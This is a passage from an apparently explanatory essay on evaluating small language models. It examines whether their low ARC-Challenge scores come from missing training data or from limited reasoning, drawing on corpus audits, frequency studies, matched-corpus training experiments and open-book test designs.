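2. Run several ranked searches for each fact, with different wording and spelling.
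3. Have a language model decide whether each passage states the fact, and make it copy out the sentence that does.
4. Remove near-identical copies and count the documents that remain.
5. Ask the model under test about each fact in several wordings, without any passage.

For the last step, the evaluator could have the model continue "The way a mineral's surface reflects light is called its" and compare the probabilities of "luster", "hardness", "mass" and "weight". One wording isn't enough, because a model's accuracy can drop when the same question uses rarer words. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) replaced nouns and verbs in test questions with synonyms, which were usually rarer in the pretraining corpora. Four OLMo and Pythia models with 1 to 7 billion parameters lost between 16% and 28% of their accuracy on three tests of everyday knowledge and language understanding.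 Some of the new sentences may have sounded odd, but another language model judged that about 95% of a sample kept their meaning. A small model may therefore miss an exam question about a fact it learned from its corpus because the exam words the fact differently.

### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched five corpora and found that question-answering accuracy rises steadily with the number of relevant documents. They counted a document as relevant if it mentions both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. They found these mentions with a program that recognises people, places and things in text. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with ten relevant documents and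 more than 55% of those with 10,000.

On Natural Questions, people who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of the documents directly. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained another after removing the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions with few.

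The document counts overstate how often the corpus gives the answer. When Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. If that rate holds generally, only about a third of the documents that mention both terms state the fact. An evaluator who counts only pairs of terms could therefore put a rare fact in the wrong group.

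Small models gain less than large ones from additional relevant documents. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on questions with few relevant documents. That figure assumes that developers keep training models as they trained BLOOM, but training also affects how much a small model learns. SmolLM2-360M scored ten times as high on TriviaQA as the slightly larger Pythia-410M.

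An overall score hides differences in accuracy between questions about common facts and questions about rare ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) makes this criticism of current evaluation practice in general. For ARC-Challenge, an evaluator who has counted the documents can report accuracy separately for questions whose rarest fact appears in, say, fewer than 10 documents, 10 to 100, and more than 100. If a model does well only in the last group, the corpus probably has too few documents containing the rarer facts for the model to learn them.

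### Frequency and procedures

Frequency also seems to affect tasks that look like pure reasoning. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave arithmetic problems to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J-6B and counted how often each number appears in its pretraining corpus, the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number in the problem was among the most frequent 10% than when it was among the least frequent 10%. For addition, the model got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the Pile.

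A model that had learned multiplication as a general procedure should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J-6B did over 20 points worse with 23. Models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters were less accurate overall and succeeded mainly with frequent numbers. The gap disappeared when converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. The model got 99.6% of these right with eight examples.

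Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the gap. Round numbers are common in text but also easy to multiply, which could explain part of it. The synonym experiment in *Lexical Popularity* is somewhat stronger evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers changed the words and kept the task the same. If frequency matters for procedures, a model that fails the pea-plant question may have seen too few worked crosses, or only crosses with other traits. The audit should therefore search for examples of the procedure as well as statements of facts.

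### Exposure and forgetting

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how models learn invented facts. They wrote 120 passages on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars and added them to the training data of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The models saw a third of the passages once, a third ten times in the same wording, and a third ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between repetitions. Training then continued on ordinary text.

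Each exposure immediately raised the probability of the right answer, but the model then lost part of the gain. The gains were largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases when the passage was always worded the same way, and smallest for conclusions that required combining several sentences, which ARC-Challenge often asks for. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but neither got better at learning new facts as training went on.

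The share of the gain that remained, *R*, fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens *t* since the last exposure:

$$R(t) \approx a\,(\log_{10} \tau - \log_{10} t)$$

Here *a* is the rate of forgetting and *τ* is the number of tokens after which none of the gain would be left. For the 7-billion-parameter model partway through training, tested on paraphrases of facts it had seen in varied wording, *a* was 0.23 and *τ* was about 87 billion tokens. By this formula, the model keeps about 68% of its gain after 100 million tokens, 45% after 1 billion and 22% after 10 billion.

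Chang and colleagues infer that a model never learns a fact if the interval between exposures is too long, because it forgets what it gained from one exposure before the next. Their estimates of this limit, *τ*, range from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens for the larger model. These are extrapolations, since the researchers measured forgetting over only about 6 billion tokens. When they cut the amount of text in each training step to a sixteenth, *τ* became dozens of times shorter, perhaps a few billion tokens. Developers with little hardware often train small models with similarly little text per step, and those models may need much more frequent exposure to a fact to learn it.

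### Storage per parameter

A model might also lack the capacity to store more facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store by training models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of invented people. The facts in these biographies were random, which makes them easy to measure in bits. Picking one university out of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and everything about one person except the name takes 47.6 bits.

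A model trained on each fact 1,000 times could store about 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the limit was about 1 bit per parameter. Models with the LLaMA and Mistral designs, which resemble most current small models, stored up to 1.3 times less than that. When each biography appeared in only one wording, models memorized the text but could answer almost no questions about it.

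In one experiment, seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, taken from biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, it stored only 1.3 times less than in the junk-free runs with 100 exposures. Junk that repeated the same few facts did not reduce what the model stored. Putting a special marker, much like a website's name, at the start of every useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

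Later work gives a higher limit. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. But it measured memory for random data, which a model doesn't have to recall to answer a question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. It also cites a much less encouraging estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model of about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

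### An estimate for a model with 400 million parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 400 million parameters can store 800 million bits. If each fact appears only 100 times in training, the limit falls to 400 million bits. If seven-eighths of the training data is also junk, it falls to about 20 million bits.

School science needs far less capacity. The 5,114 explanations in WorldTree V2 average 5.6 facts each, so they contain at most about 29,000 different facts, and probably many fewer because facts recur. If each fact takes 50 bits, about as much as one invented biography, they come to 1.4 million bits, which is 0.4% of the 400 million bits and 7% of the 20 million. Science makes up much less than an eighth of most web text, so the loss from irrelevant text could be larger. Even another tenfold loss would leave 2 million bits, slightly more than the facts need.

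So a model of this size probably has room for the facts in ARC, and the number of times each fact appears during training is a more likely limit. The table shows that number by how common the fact is in the corpus and how long training lasts.

| The corpus states the fact once every | 8.5 billion tokens | 150 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 850 | 15,000 | 200,000 |
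| 100 million tokens | 85 | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| 1 billion tokens | about 9 | 150 | 2,000 |
| 10 billion tokens | about 1 | 15 | 200 |

A fact that occurs once every billion tokens appears about 9 times in the shortest training run and 2,000 times in the longest. The 402-million-parameter models of Kim and colleagues, which had the shortest run, all scored below chance on ARC-Challenge. Ettin-400M, from a family trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, scored well above chance. This gap is consistent with the difference in exposure, but the corpora and training methods also differed.

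Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can store when it is full, so a model with spare capacity may learn a fact from fewer than one hundred exposures. The number needed also depends on how varied the wording is and how much else the model is learning.

A more reliable way to separate rare facts from unlearned ones is to test a larger model trained on the same corpus. The Pythia models, for example, come in many sizes and were all trained on the Pile. If Pythia-6.9B can correctly define luster and Pythia-410M can't, explanations of luster appear in the Pile often enough for some models to learn it, but the smaller one didn't. If none of the models can define it and the audit finds only three passages about it, the fact is probably too rare.

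### How the audit can be wrong

The audit can count a fact as present when the tested model had no real chance to learn it. The language model that judges the passages may fill in a missing step from its own knowledge. A passage may be a copy of the exam question, which gives the answer to that question without explaining it. Developers don't always train on a whole corpus, so the tested model may never have seen the document that the evaluator found.

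A search can also miss facts that are in the corpus. The relevant page may rank just below the cutoff, or use none of the words in the query. Some facts are spread over several sentences, and others are so obvious that writers only imply them. For example, a corpus may have no sentence stating that people can see shiny things, even if thousands of its stories imply it.

An evaluator can estimate both kinds of error by checking a sample of facts by hand. Suppose the audit marks a share *o* of the facts as present. If it recognises a share *s* of the facts that really are present and wrongly accepts a share *e* of those that are absent, the true share *p* is:

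$$p = \frac{o - e}{s - e}$$

If the audit marks 70% of the facts as present in the corpus, including 85% of those that are present and 10% of those that are absent, the true share is (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10), or 80%. This correction matters because questions need several facts. Under the earlier formula with four facts per question, a perfect reasoner that had learned everything in the corpus would score 43.0% if the corpus contained 70% of the facts and 55.7% if it contained 80%.

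Both figures are far above chance. If such a model scores 26%, facts missing from the corpus are not enough to explain the score under these assumptions. Either the model didn't learn many of the facts that were in the corpus, or it couldn't use them.

### When the corpus is closed

None of these searches is possible if the developer keeps the corpus secret. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the open corpus used to train OLMo-1B, reports that OLMo-1B scored 34.5% on ARC-Challenge and StableLM2 scored 43.8%. StableLM2's developers hadn't shared the composition of its training data. An evaluator can search Dolma for the luster fact but can't check whether StableLM2 scored higher because its corpus contained more school science.

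When a model's training data is closed, an open corpus can serve as a rough substitute. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in OpenWebText and scaled up the counts. They also found that ranking TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents gave much the same order in five open corpora, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in all five is probably rare in a closed web corpus too. But searching an open corpus won't find text the developer added, such as StableLM2's rewritten text.

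The evaluator can still ask a closed model directly what luster is. If the model answers incorrectly, the evaluator can't tell whether the training corpus left the fact out, mentioned it twice or explained it a thousand times.

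## Training the same model on different corpora

An audit can show that a corpus contains few explanations of luster, but not how the model would have scored if there had been many. The most direct way to find out is to train the same model again on different text. If both models have the same design and training budget, any difference in their scores beyond the usual noise comes from the text.

### One recipe and four corpora

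The below-chance scores discussed earlier come from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on different corpora, using the same training settings for every run. The smallest models trained on 8.5 billion tokens, the middle ones on 26 billion and the largest on 60 billion. That is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the smallest size on 26 billion tokens.

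C4 and OpenWebText are older collections of web pages. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu are newer and more selective, and FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that look educational. OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens, so it appears only in the shortest runs. The table shows plain accuracy on ARC-Challenge, in per cent, without worked examples.

| Corpus | 402 million parameters, 8.5 billion tokens | 402 million parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.33 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 3.36 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
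|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 23.81 | 28.24 | 31.83 | 38.82 |
| DCLM | 21.59 | 26.19 | 27.65 | 34.81 |
| C4 | 20.65 | 20.99 | 24.49 | 26.79 |
| OpenWebText | 17.83 | – | – | – |

The largest model scores near chance after training on C4 but 12 points higher, far above chance, after training on FineWeb-Edu. Its design and number of parameters were the same in both cases, so the gain came from the training text, and the C4 score alone doesn't show that the model's size or design is at fault.

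After 26 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the smallest model scored 1.45 points higher than the largest model trained on C4. It had an eighth of the parameters and used about a nineteenth of the compute. The difference in scores is within the noise, so it is safer to treat them as equal.

Tripling the number of training tokens raised the smallest model's score by more than 4 points when it was trained on FineWeb-Edu or DCLM, but by less than half a point when it was trained on C4. If facts about minerals are rare enough in C4, a model may forget each one before seeing it again, and tripling the tokens doesn't change how far apart the mentions are. This explanation would fit the forgetting experiments described earlier, though Kim and colleagues did not test it.

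The ranking of the corpora doesn't depend on a lucky sample. Across the five short runs with each of the three larger corpora, the lowest score with FineWeb-Edu (23.38%) was above the highest with DCLM (22.18%), and the lowest with DCLM (20.99%) was above the highest with C4 (20.73%). But all these scores are within or below the guessing range, so the differences may reflect how strongly each model favors wrong options rather than how much science it has learned.

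Answer length doesn't explain why FineWeb-Edu scores higher than DCLM either. FineWeb-Edu also led in separate runs on 70 billion tokens, which were scored by length-normalised accuracy. A 1.34-billion-parameter model scored 38.1% with FineWeb-Edu and 34.2% with DCLM, and a 3.33-billion-parameter model scored 44.1% with FineWeb-Edu and 39.6% with DCLM. Each score is averaged over three runs. These runs did not include C4, so a preference for short options could still explain some of its shortfall.

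The largest model trained on C4 scored near chance on school science but did better than its FineWeb-Edu counterpart on two tests about everyday situations. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 49.0%, the best of the three models, compared with 46.6% for FineWeb-Edu. On PIQA, which asks how to do practical things with everyday objects, it scored 76.3%, compared with 75.1% for FineWeb-Edu.

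### Measuring the match between a corpus and a test

Kim and colleagues wanted to know how much of this pattern they could predict from word counts alone. They compared the word frequencies of each corpus with those of each benchmark, using a measure called unigram cross-entropy (UCE):

$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q, P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w) \log_2 P(w)$$

Here *Q*(*w*) is the share of the benchmark's words that are *w*, and *P*(*w*) is the same share for the corpus. The sum runs over every word in the benchmark, and a lower value means a closer match.

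Suppose a benchmark consisted of only two words, "the" and "mineral", in equal numbers. If one corpus word in 16 is "the" and one in 65,536 is "mineral", the two words contribute 4 and 16 bits, and the UCE is their average, 10 bits. In a corpus where "mineral" appears four times as often, it contributes 14 bits and the UCE falls to 9.

For ARC-Challenge, the UCE was 11.08 bits with FineWeb-Edu, 11.39 with DCLM, 11.47 with C4 and 11.56 with OpenWebText. The scores follow the same order. The 0.39-bit difference between FineWeb-Edu and C4 means that the benchmark's words are, on a geometric average, about 1.3 times as common in FineWeb-Edu as in C4. That seems small for a 12-point gap in scores, but the average includes words like "the", which are common in every corpus, so the difference for words like "luster" could be much larger.

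The corpora hardly differ in which words they contain. Counting every occurrence, each corpus includes about 99.9% of the words in ARC-Challenge, or all but a few dozen of roughly 110,000. The share is lower when each distinct word counts once. Kim and colleagues found that 5% samples of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu contained 94% to 96% of the distinct words in groups of seven and ten benchmarks. The missing words are so rare in the benchmarks that they contribute less than 0.2% of the UCE.

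UCE also predicted the order of the corpora on the other benchmarks in the main experiment, including those where training on C4 gave the best result. In a comparison with four other measures on nine benchmarks, UCE predicted all nine orders correctly, three of the others predicted seven each, and one predicted only one. This is better evidence for UCE than the ARC-Challenge result alone, because three corpora have only six possible orders and most of the measures predicted the ARC-Challenge order correctly.

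But a passing mention of luster adds as much to a word count as an explanation of it. Kim and colleagues say the measure misses syntax and the way facts occur together, and it failed to predict scores on tests of grammar and arithmetic. It probably predicts ARC-Challenge scores because a corpus with many mentions of minerals usually also has many sentences that explain them.

### Whether the corpora contained the exam questions

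Another possible explanation for FineWeb-Edu's better scores is that the corpus contains the benchmark questions. To check, Kim and colleagues searched samples of up to a million documents from each corpus for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark question or its options. They found matches for two of the 2,590 Challenge questions in DCLM (0.08%), one in FineWeb-Edu (0.04%) and none in C4 or OpenWebText.

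A million documents is less than 0.5% of the version of FineWeb-Edu used, so the samples could miss most copies of test questions. A further check on the runs with 70 billion tokens flagged two ARC-Challenge test questions for DCLM and four for FineWeb-Edu. Answering all four correctly from memory would raise a model's score by at most 0.34 percentage points.

They also removed every matching document from all of DCLM, 0.13% of its 630 million documents, and trained new 1.34-billion-parameter models on the rest. The average score over seven benchmarks changed by about half a point or less. They did not repeat this experiment with FineWeb-Edu.

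Exact copies therefore can't explain a 12-point gap, but the search would miss reworded questions and may also miss short ones. The barometer question and its four options total twelve words, so they contain no run of thirteen words.

### Choosing documents within one corpus

C4 and FineWeb-Edu differ in much more than their word frequencies, including which sites they draw on and how their makers cleaned the pages. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by selecting documents from a single corpus. For each document *r*, they calculated how the cross-entropy *H*, the same quantity as the UCE, would change without it:

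$$\Delta H_r = H(Q, P^{\setminus r}) - H(Q, P)$$

Here *P*<sup>\\*r*</sup> is the corpus's word distribution after removing the document, and the target *Q* combines the words of seven benchmarks, including both ARC sets. If the result is positive, the corpus matches *Q* less well without the document, so the document is worth keeping. They ranked all documents this way, kept the best 20% and trained models on 70 billion tokens from that selection.

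They compared this filter with random selection and with BETR, an existing method that selects documents close in meaning to the benchmark questions. The table gives length-normalised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size and source | Random documents | Chosen by word frequency | Chosen by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion, DCLM | 34.2 | 38.2 | 43.3 |
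| 1.34 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 38.1 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 3.33 billion, DCLM | 39.6 | 44.7 | 46.5 |
| 3.33 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 44.1 | 45.0 | 44.9 |

When trained on a well-chosen fifth of DCLM, the smaller model gained up to 9 points and scored higher than the same model trained on random documents from FineWeb-Edu. The gains within FineWeb-Edu were smaller, perhaps because so much of it already resembles school science.

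The filter probably helps by selecting text that suits the test, rather than text that is cleaner in general. When Kim and colleagues used the filter to target three other benchmarks, the 3.33-billion-parameter models scored an average of 1.7 points lower on the original seven than models trained on randomly selected text.

BETR did better than the word-frequency filter on ARC-Challenge in three of the table's four rows, though it lowered the combined UCE much less. This doesn't establish that meaning matters more than word frequency, because BETR may have matched ARC-Challenge's own vocabulary better than the filter did. The combined UCE would barely reflect such a match, since ARC-Challenge supplies 0.7% of the words in the combined target, while HellaSwag and a similar benchmark supply 84%. Both methods also used the benchmark to select text, so a developer who just adds good science text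 should expect a smaller gain.

### A corpus that stops at grade 5

A stricter approach is to decide in advance what a model may learn. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 88 billion tokens meant to exclude anything taught after grade 5 in American schools. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on this corpus, and a control model of the same size, with the same recipe, on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu.

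The restricted corpus also came from FineWeb-Edu. Li and colleagues discarded documents in which more than 5% of the words are usually learned after age 12. They had a language model assign grade levels to a sample of the rest. Labelling everything this way would have cost about $46 million, so they used the sample to train cheaper classifiers that could sort the whole collection. They then removed documents with algebraic notation and, finally, documents with terms typical of higher grades.

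On a test set of 460 passages from textbooks and school reading lists, the filter rejected every passage above grade 5 and about 65% of the elementary ones. Li and colleagues accepted that loss because they wanted a sharp boundary. On a second collection, the filter kept 2.48% of 6,000 passages above the boundary, but only three of the passages it kept clearly contained more advanced ideas.

The models' answers reflect the difference. LittleLearner describes gravity as pulling everything down, while the control describes it as a force between any two objects. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum mechanics, LittleLearner answers that it is "a cat with two faces".

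To test factual knowledge, Li and colleagues used science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which a language model had sorted by school level. LittleLearner could answer many of the questions within the elementary curriculum, but its accuracy fell sharply on those beyond it. The control did about equally well on both sets, so the advanced questions were probably not too hard for a model of this size.

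The mathematics test was MathCAMPS, a set of generated problems labelled by grade. LittleLearner roughly kept up with the control through grade 5 and fell further behind at each later stage. On grade 8 problems, giving each model 1,024 attempts didn't close the gap. LittleLearner's success rate there is less than half of the control's according to the paper's main text but about two-thirds according to the appendix, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

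Li and colleagues then tried three ways of getting the model past the boundary:

- **More parameters.** They trained versions of both models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Larger versions of LittleLearner did better through grade 5 and somewhat better in grades 6 and 7, where many problems still rely on elementary arithmetic. In grade 8, all three sizes stayed close to zero. The smallest LittleLearner beat its control on elementary problems, perhaps because it had no advanced material to store.
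- **Further training.** They fine-tuned the 5-billion-parameter models on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. LittleLearner improved within its grades and only slightly beyond them. The results were the same whether the reinforcement learning used elementary problems or problems from all grades, although the latter helped the control considerably.
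- **Examples in the prompt.** They put three worked examples of the relevant type of problem in front of each question. The table shows the fine-tuned model's accuracy, in per cent.

| Prompt | Through grade 5 | Beyond grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.0 | 6.0 |
| Examples worked out in ordinary sentences | 36.8 | 5.9 |
| Examples worked out in equations only | 17.0 | 1.6 |
| Examples with answers only | 9.2 | 0.2 |

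The model copied the style of the examples, giving much shorter answers after short examples, but it did not pick up the method. Explaining the method step by step in the prompt made no difference either.

The restricted corpus differs from its source in style as well as content. In the textbook test, the elementary passages that the filter kept averaged 13.3 words per sentence, compared with 21.7 for those it removed. LittleLearner may therefore do poorly on some questions because their sentences are long rather than because it lacks the ideas. This matters less for the mathematics results, because Li and colleagues checked that the problems above and below the boundary were about equally easy to read.

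The control also did poorly at advanced mathematics. In a side experiment with 2-billion-parameter models, it solved 4.6% of the problems beyond grade 5, compared with 1.1% for LittleLearner. When both models read numbers one digit at a time, the control's score rose to 10.3% and LittleLearner's to 1.8%. Training on text above grade 5 was evidently necessary for these problems, but it still left most of them unsolved.

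### What the grade boundary implies for ARC

Li and colleagues report no ARC-Challenge score for any of these models. They list ARC among their post-training data, so only a test before post-training would give a score uncontaminated by that data.

The grade labels that Clark and colleagues published with the questions allow a rough prediction of LittleLearner's score. About 68% of the Challenge questions come from grades 6 to 9. Suppose the control scored 40% in every grade, and LittleLearner matched it up to grade 5 and guessed on the rest. LittleLearner's expected score would be 0.32 × 40 + 0.68 × 25, or 29.8%. If the control scored 35%, LittleLearner would score 28.2%, barely outside the guessing range. The overall score alone would then not show that LittleLearner did as well as the control on the questions its corpus had prepared it for.

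Results by grade would show this directly, although grade labels are only a rough guide to what a question requires. A grade 8 exam can ask about something pupils learned in grade 4. Models also don't learn in the order of the curriculum. LittleLearner was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although pupils learn to divide by one-digit numbers first.

### A model that knows nothing after 1930

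In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Its "modern twin" has the same architecture and used the same amount of compute, but was trained on FineWeb, a general collection of modern web pages. Both models have 13 billion parameters, more than the small models usually tested on ARC, but the comparison works the same way.

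On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Some of the questions required knowledge that nobody had in 1930, as a question about DNA's double helix would. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half. The two models performed similarly on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic.

The fixed set of questions made one model look much weaker than it was, because about half of the difference in scores came from questions whose answers its corpus was very unlikely to contain. The results don't include an ARC-Challenge score, so the effect on that test could be larger or smaller. The filter would keep the question about luster, since mineralogists were describing luster long before 1930.

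The cause of the other half is less clear. Levine and colleagues suspect the quality of the text, which software transcribed from scanned pages. In their experiments, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A model can therefore fail to learn a fact in its corpus if the sentence stating it is full of transcription errors.

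The talkie-lm team also suspects that differences in subject matter contribute to the gap between the two models. According to the project's code documentation, the two corpora cover significantly different subjects as well as different periods. Some later information also got past the date cutoff. The model trained on the earlier corpus knows some details of the Second World War, which would tend to make the gap look smaller than it should. Both models are available for download in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, so other researchers can run their own comparisons.

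### Arkios without a control

Arkios, a model by Regmi and colleagues, scored 36.6%, compared with published scores of about 30% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 31% for OLMo-1B, which trained on 20 times as many tokens. Its developers credit part of its lead over similar models to their educational corpus, which was largely FineWeb-Edu, but nobody trained a matched control to test this.

The models also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training code. Regmi and colleagues don't state how many worked examples the models were given for the published scores, which matters because Arkios's own score rises to 41.7% with 25 examples.

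In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, replacing C4 with FineWeb-Edu raised the plain accuracy of a 1.33-billion-parameter model by 7.3 points with everything else unchanged. The choice of corpus can evidently produce a lead as large as the one Arkios has over TinyLlama and OLMo-1B. This makes it more credible that the corpus explains Arkios's lead, but doesn't show that it does.

### What the better corpus supplied

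A matched control shows that the training text caused the difference in scores, but not which property of the text was responsible. For example, a page from a school science site might read: "Which property can you see without any tools? Luster, because it is the way the surface reflects light. To test hardness, you would have to scratch the sample." This page states two facts needed to answer the mineral question, is worded much like an exam question, and rules out an option by considering what each measurement involves, which is the inference required to answer the question. A model trained on thousands of such pages could improve for any of these reasons.

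The total score doesn't show whether a change of corpus improved the model's knowledge or its reasoning. The largest model scored 26.79% when trained on C4 and 38.82% when trained on FineWeb-Edu. By the earlier formula, a perfect reasoner would make the same gain if the share of facts it knew rose from 39% to 66%, and a model that knew all the facts would make it if the share of questions it reasoned through correctly rose from 2% to 18%.

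Wording is the easiest of the three explanations to test. If FineWeb-Edu mainly made the answer options more familiar, its lead should shrink when the evaluator corrects each option for its prior likelihood. To test for facts, the evaluator can ask both models directly about the facts the questions require, such as what luster is. If both answer equally many of these correctly and one still scores much higher on the benchmark, the extra text probably supplied something other than facts. Removing a single subject from the corpus, as researchers have done with biology, also helps narrow down the explanations.

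### Procedures also come from the corpus

The remaining explanation, that educational text teaches methods of reasoning, has some direct support. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes, Bae and colleagues (2024) looked for the pretraining documents that most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They examined 2.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining data and compared factual questions with three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

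For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each one. For mathematical problems of the same kind, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence the others. Ruis and colleagues read the most influential documents and found that many demonstrated a method, with a formula or in computer code. They conclude that the models solved such problems by a general method learned from documents that did something similar, rather than by looking up stored answers.

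The study covers only simple mathematics and a small part of the pretraining data, and both models are larger than those that score near chance on ARC-Challenge. If school science works the same way, though, a model would need text about luster to learn the fact about luster, but it could learn the procedure of working out what each measurement requires from pages about cooking or car repair.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides more evidence that knowledge and reasoning can be separated. In its experiments, language models were trained first on abstract, structured data with no facts about the world, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The abstract data improved what the models learned afterwards. A change of corpus could therefore raise an ARC score without adding any science text.

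A coverage gap can cause a capability gap, which makes the two harder to distinguish. Suppose a small model reads the rules for a genetic cross in the prompt and still can't work out the offspring of two pea plants. By the definition used so far, it has a capability gap, because it can't use the information it was given. But the reason may be that its corpus contained almost no worked examples of combining possibilities in a grid, which is a coverage gap. LittleLearner seems to have this problem with grade 8 mathematics. It failed even when the prompt explained the method, while the same design trained on broader text did better.

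"Capability gap" describes what such a model can do now, and "coverage gap" describes one possible cause. Someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know only what it can do. A developer trying to fix it also needs to know the cause, and may do better to add worked problems to its training data than to add parameters.

Comparing different models trained on the same corpus gives meaning to the claim that a model can't reason, even if the claim is impossible to prove outright because there is always some text the model has not read. Trained on the same elementary text, the larger versions of LittleLearner solved more of the grade 6 and 7 problems than the smaller ones did, which shows a difference in capability. A model's ability to generalize from its corpus also has limits. With several Python programs in the prompt, talkie could write a decoding function by changing one plus sign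 in the encoding function to a minus, although it had read nothing about digital computers. Its successes didn't go beyond one-line programs and small edits of this kind.

### Running a comparison

Matched controls for a small model would cost about $1,000, enough for three training runs on each of two corpora. This estimate is based on Arkios, which Regmi and colleagues trained for about $2,500 in 79 hours on eight graphics processors. Training cost is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so each run of a 402-million-parameter model on 26 billion tokens would cost around $170 with equally efficient code. Researchers who can't afford this can begin with DataDecide, a public set of small models trained on many different corpora.

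The shortest runs by Kim and colleagues are a poor design to copy, because all 16 scored within or below the guessing range. With 26 billion training tokens, the 7-point gap between C4 and FineWeb-Edu was much larger than the variation of about 1 point between samples of the same corpus.

A developer could test what the extra text supplies by training four models. One would use a general corpus unchanged, and the others would use the same corpus with an equal small share replaced by plain statements of science facts, exam-style questions about history, or worked problems about invented objects. If only the science facts raise the ARC-Challenge score, the model probably lacked knowledge. If the history questions help as much as the science facts, the wording of the test was a large part of the problem. If the worked problems help, the model lacked practice in reasoning. If nothing helps, the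 developer would need to try a larger share or a longer run before concluding that the model is the limit, since even tripling the training text made almost no difference to the smallest model on C4.

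## Giving the model the missing facts

Training on a new corpus can change a model's facts, methods and familiarity with exam wording all at once. Adding a few facts to the prompt changes much less and requires no training. Suppose a small model gets the mineral question wrong, but gets it right when the prompt includes a definition of luster. The model could evidently make the inference but lacked the fact or failed to recall it. If it still gets the question wrong, a missing fact was not the only problem.

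### The open-book test and its controls

The evaluator runs the questions closed-book, then open-book with the needed facts in front of each one. A higher open-book score may mean that the model reasoned with the facts, but a model can also improve by choosing an option whose words it has just read. Control prompts help to tell these apart. For the mineral question, the prompts could look like this:

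| Prompt | Text before the question | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | What the model can do alone |
| Needed facts | "Luster is the way a mineral's surface reflects light. Testing hardness means scratching the mineral. Finding mass takes a balance. Finding weight takes a scale." | Whether the model can work out the answer |
| Unrelated facts | Four facts from another question, such as "Freezing turns a liquid into a solid." | The effect of any extra science text |
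| Facts about wrong options | "Diamond has the greatest hardness of any mineral. A rock has the same mass on the Moon." | Whether the model favors options that the prompt mentions |
| Answer stated | "Luster is the property of a mineral that you can determine just by looking at it." | Whether the model can use the prompt at all |

The facts about wrong options must not help answer the question. "Testing hardness means scratching the mineral" is about a wrong option but helps rule it out, so it belongs with the needed facts. The control prompts should also be about as long as the prompt with the needed facts, since length alone can affect the score.

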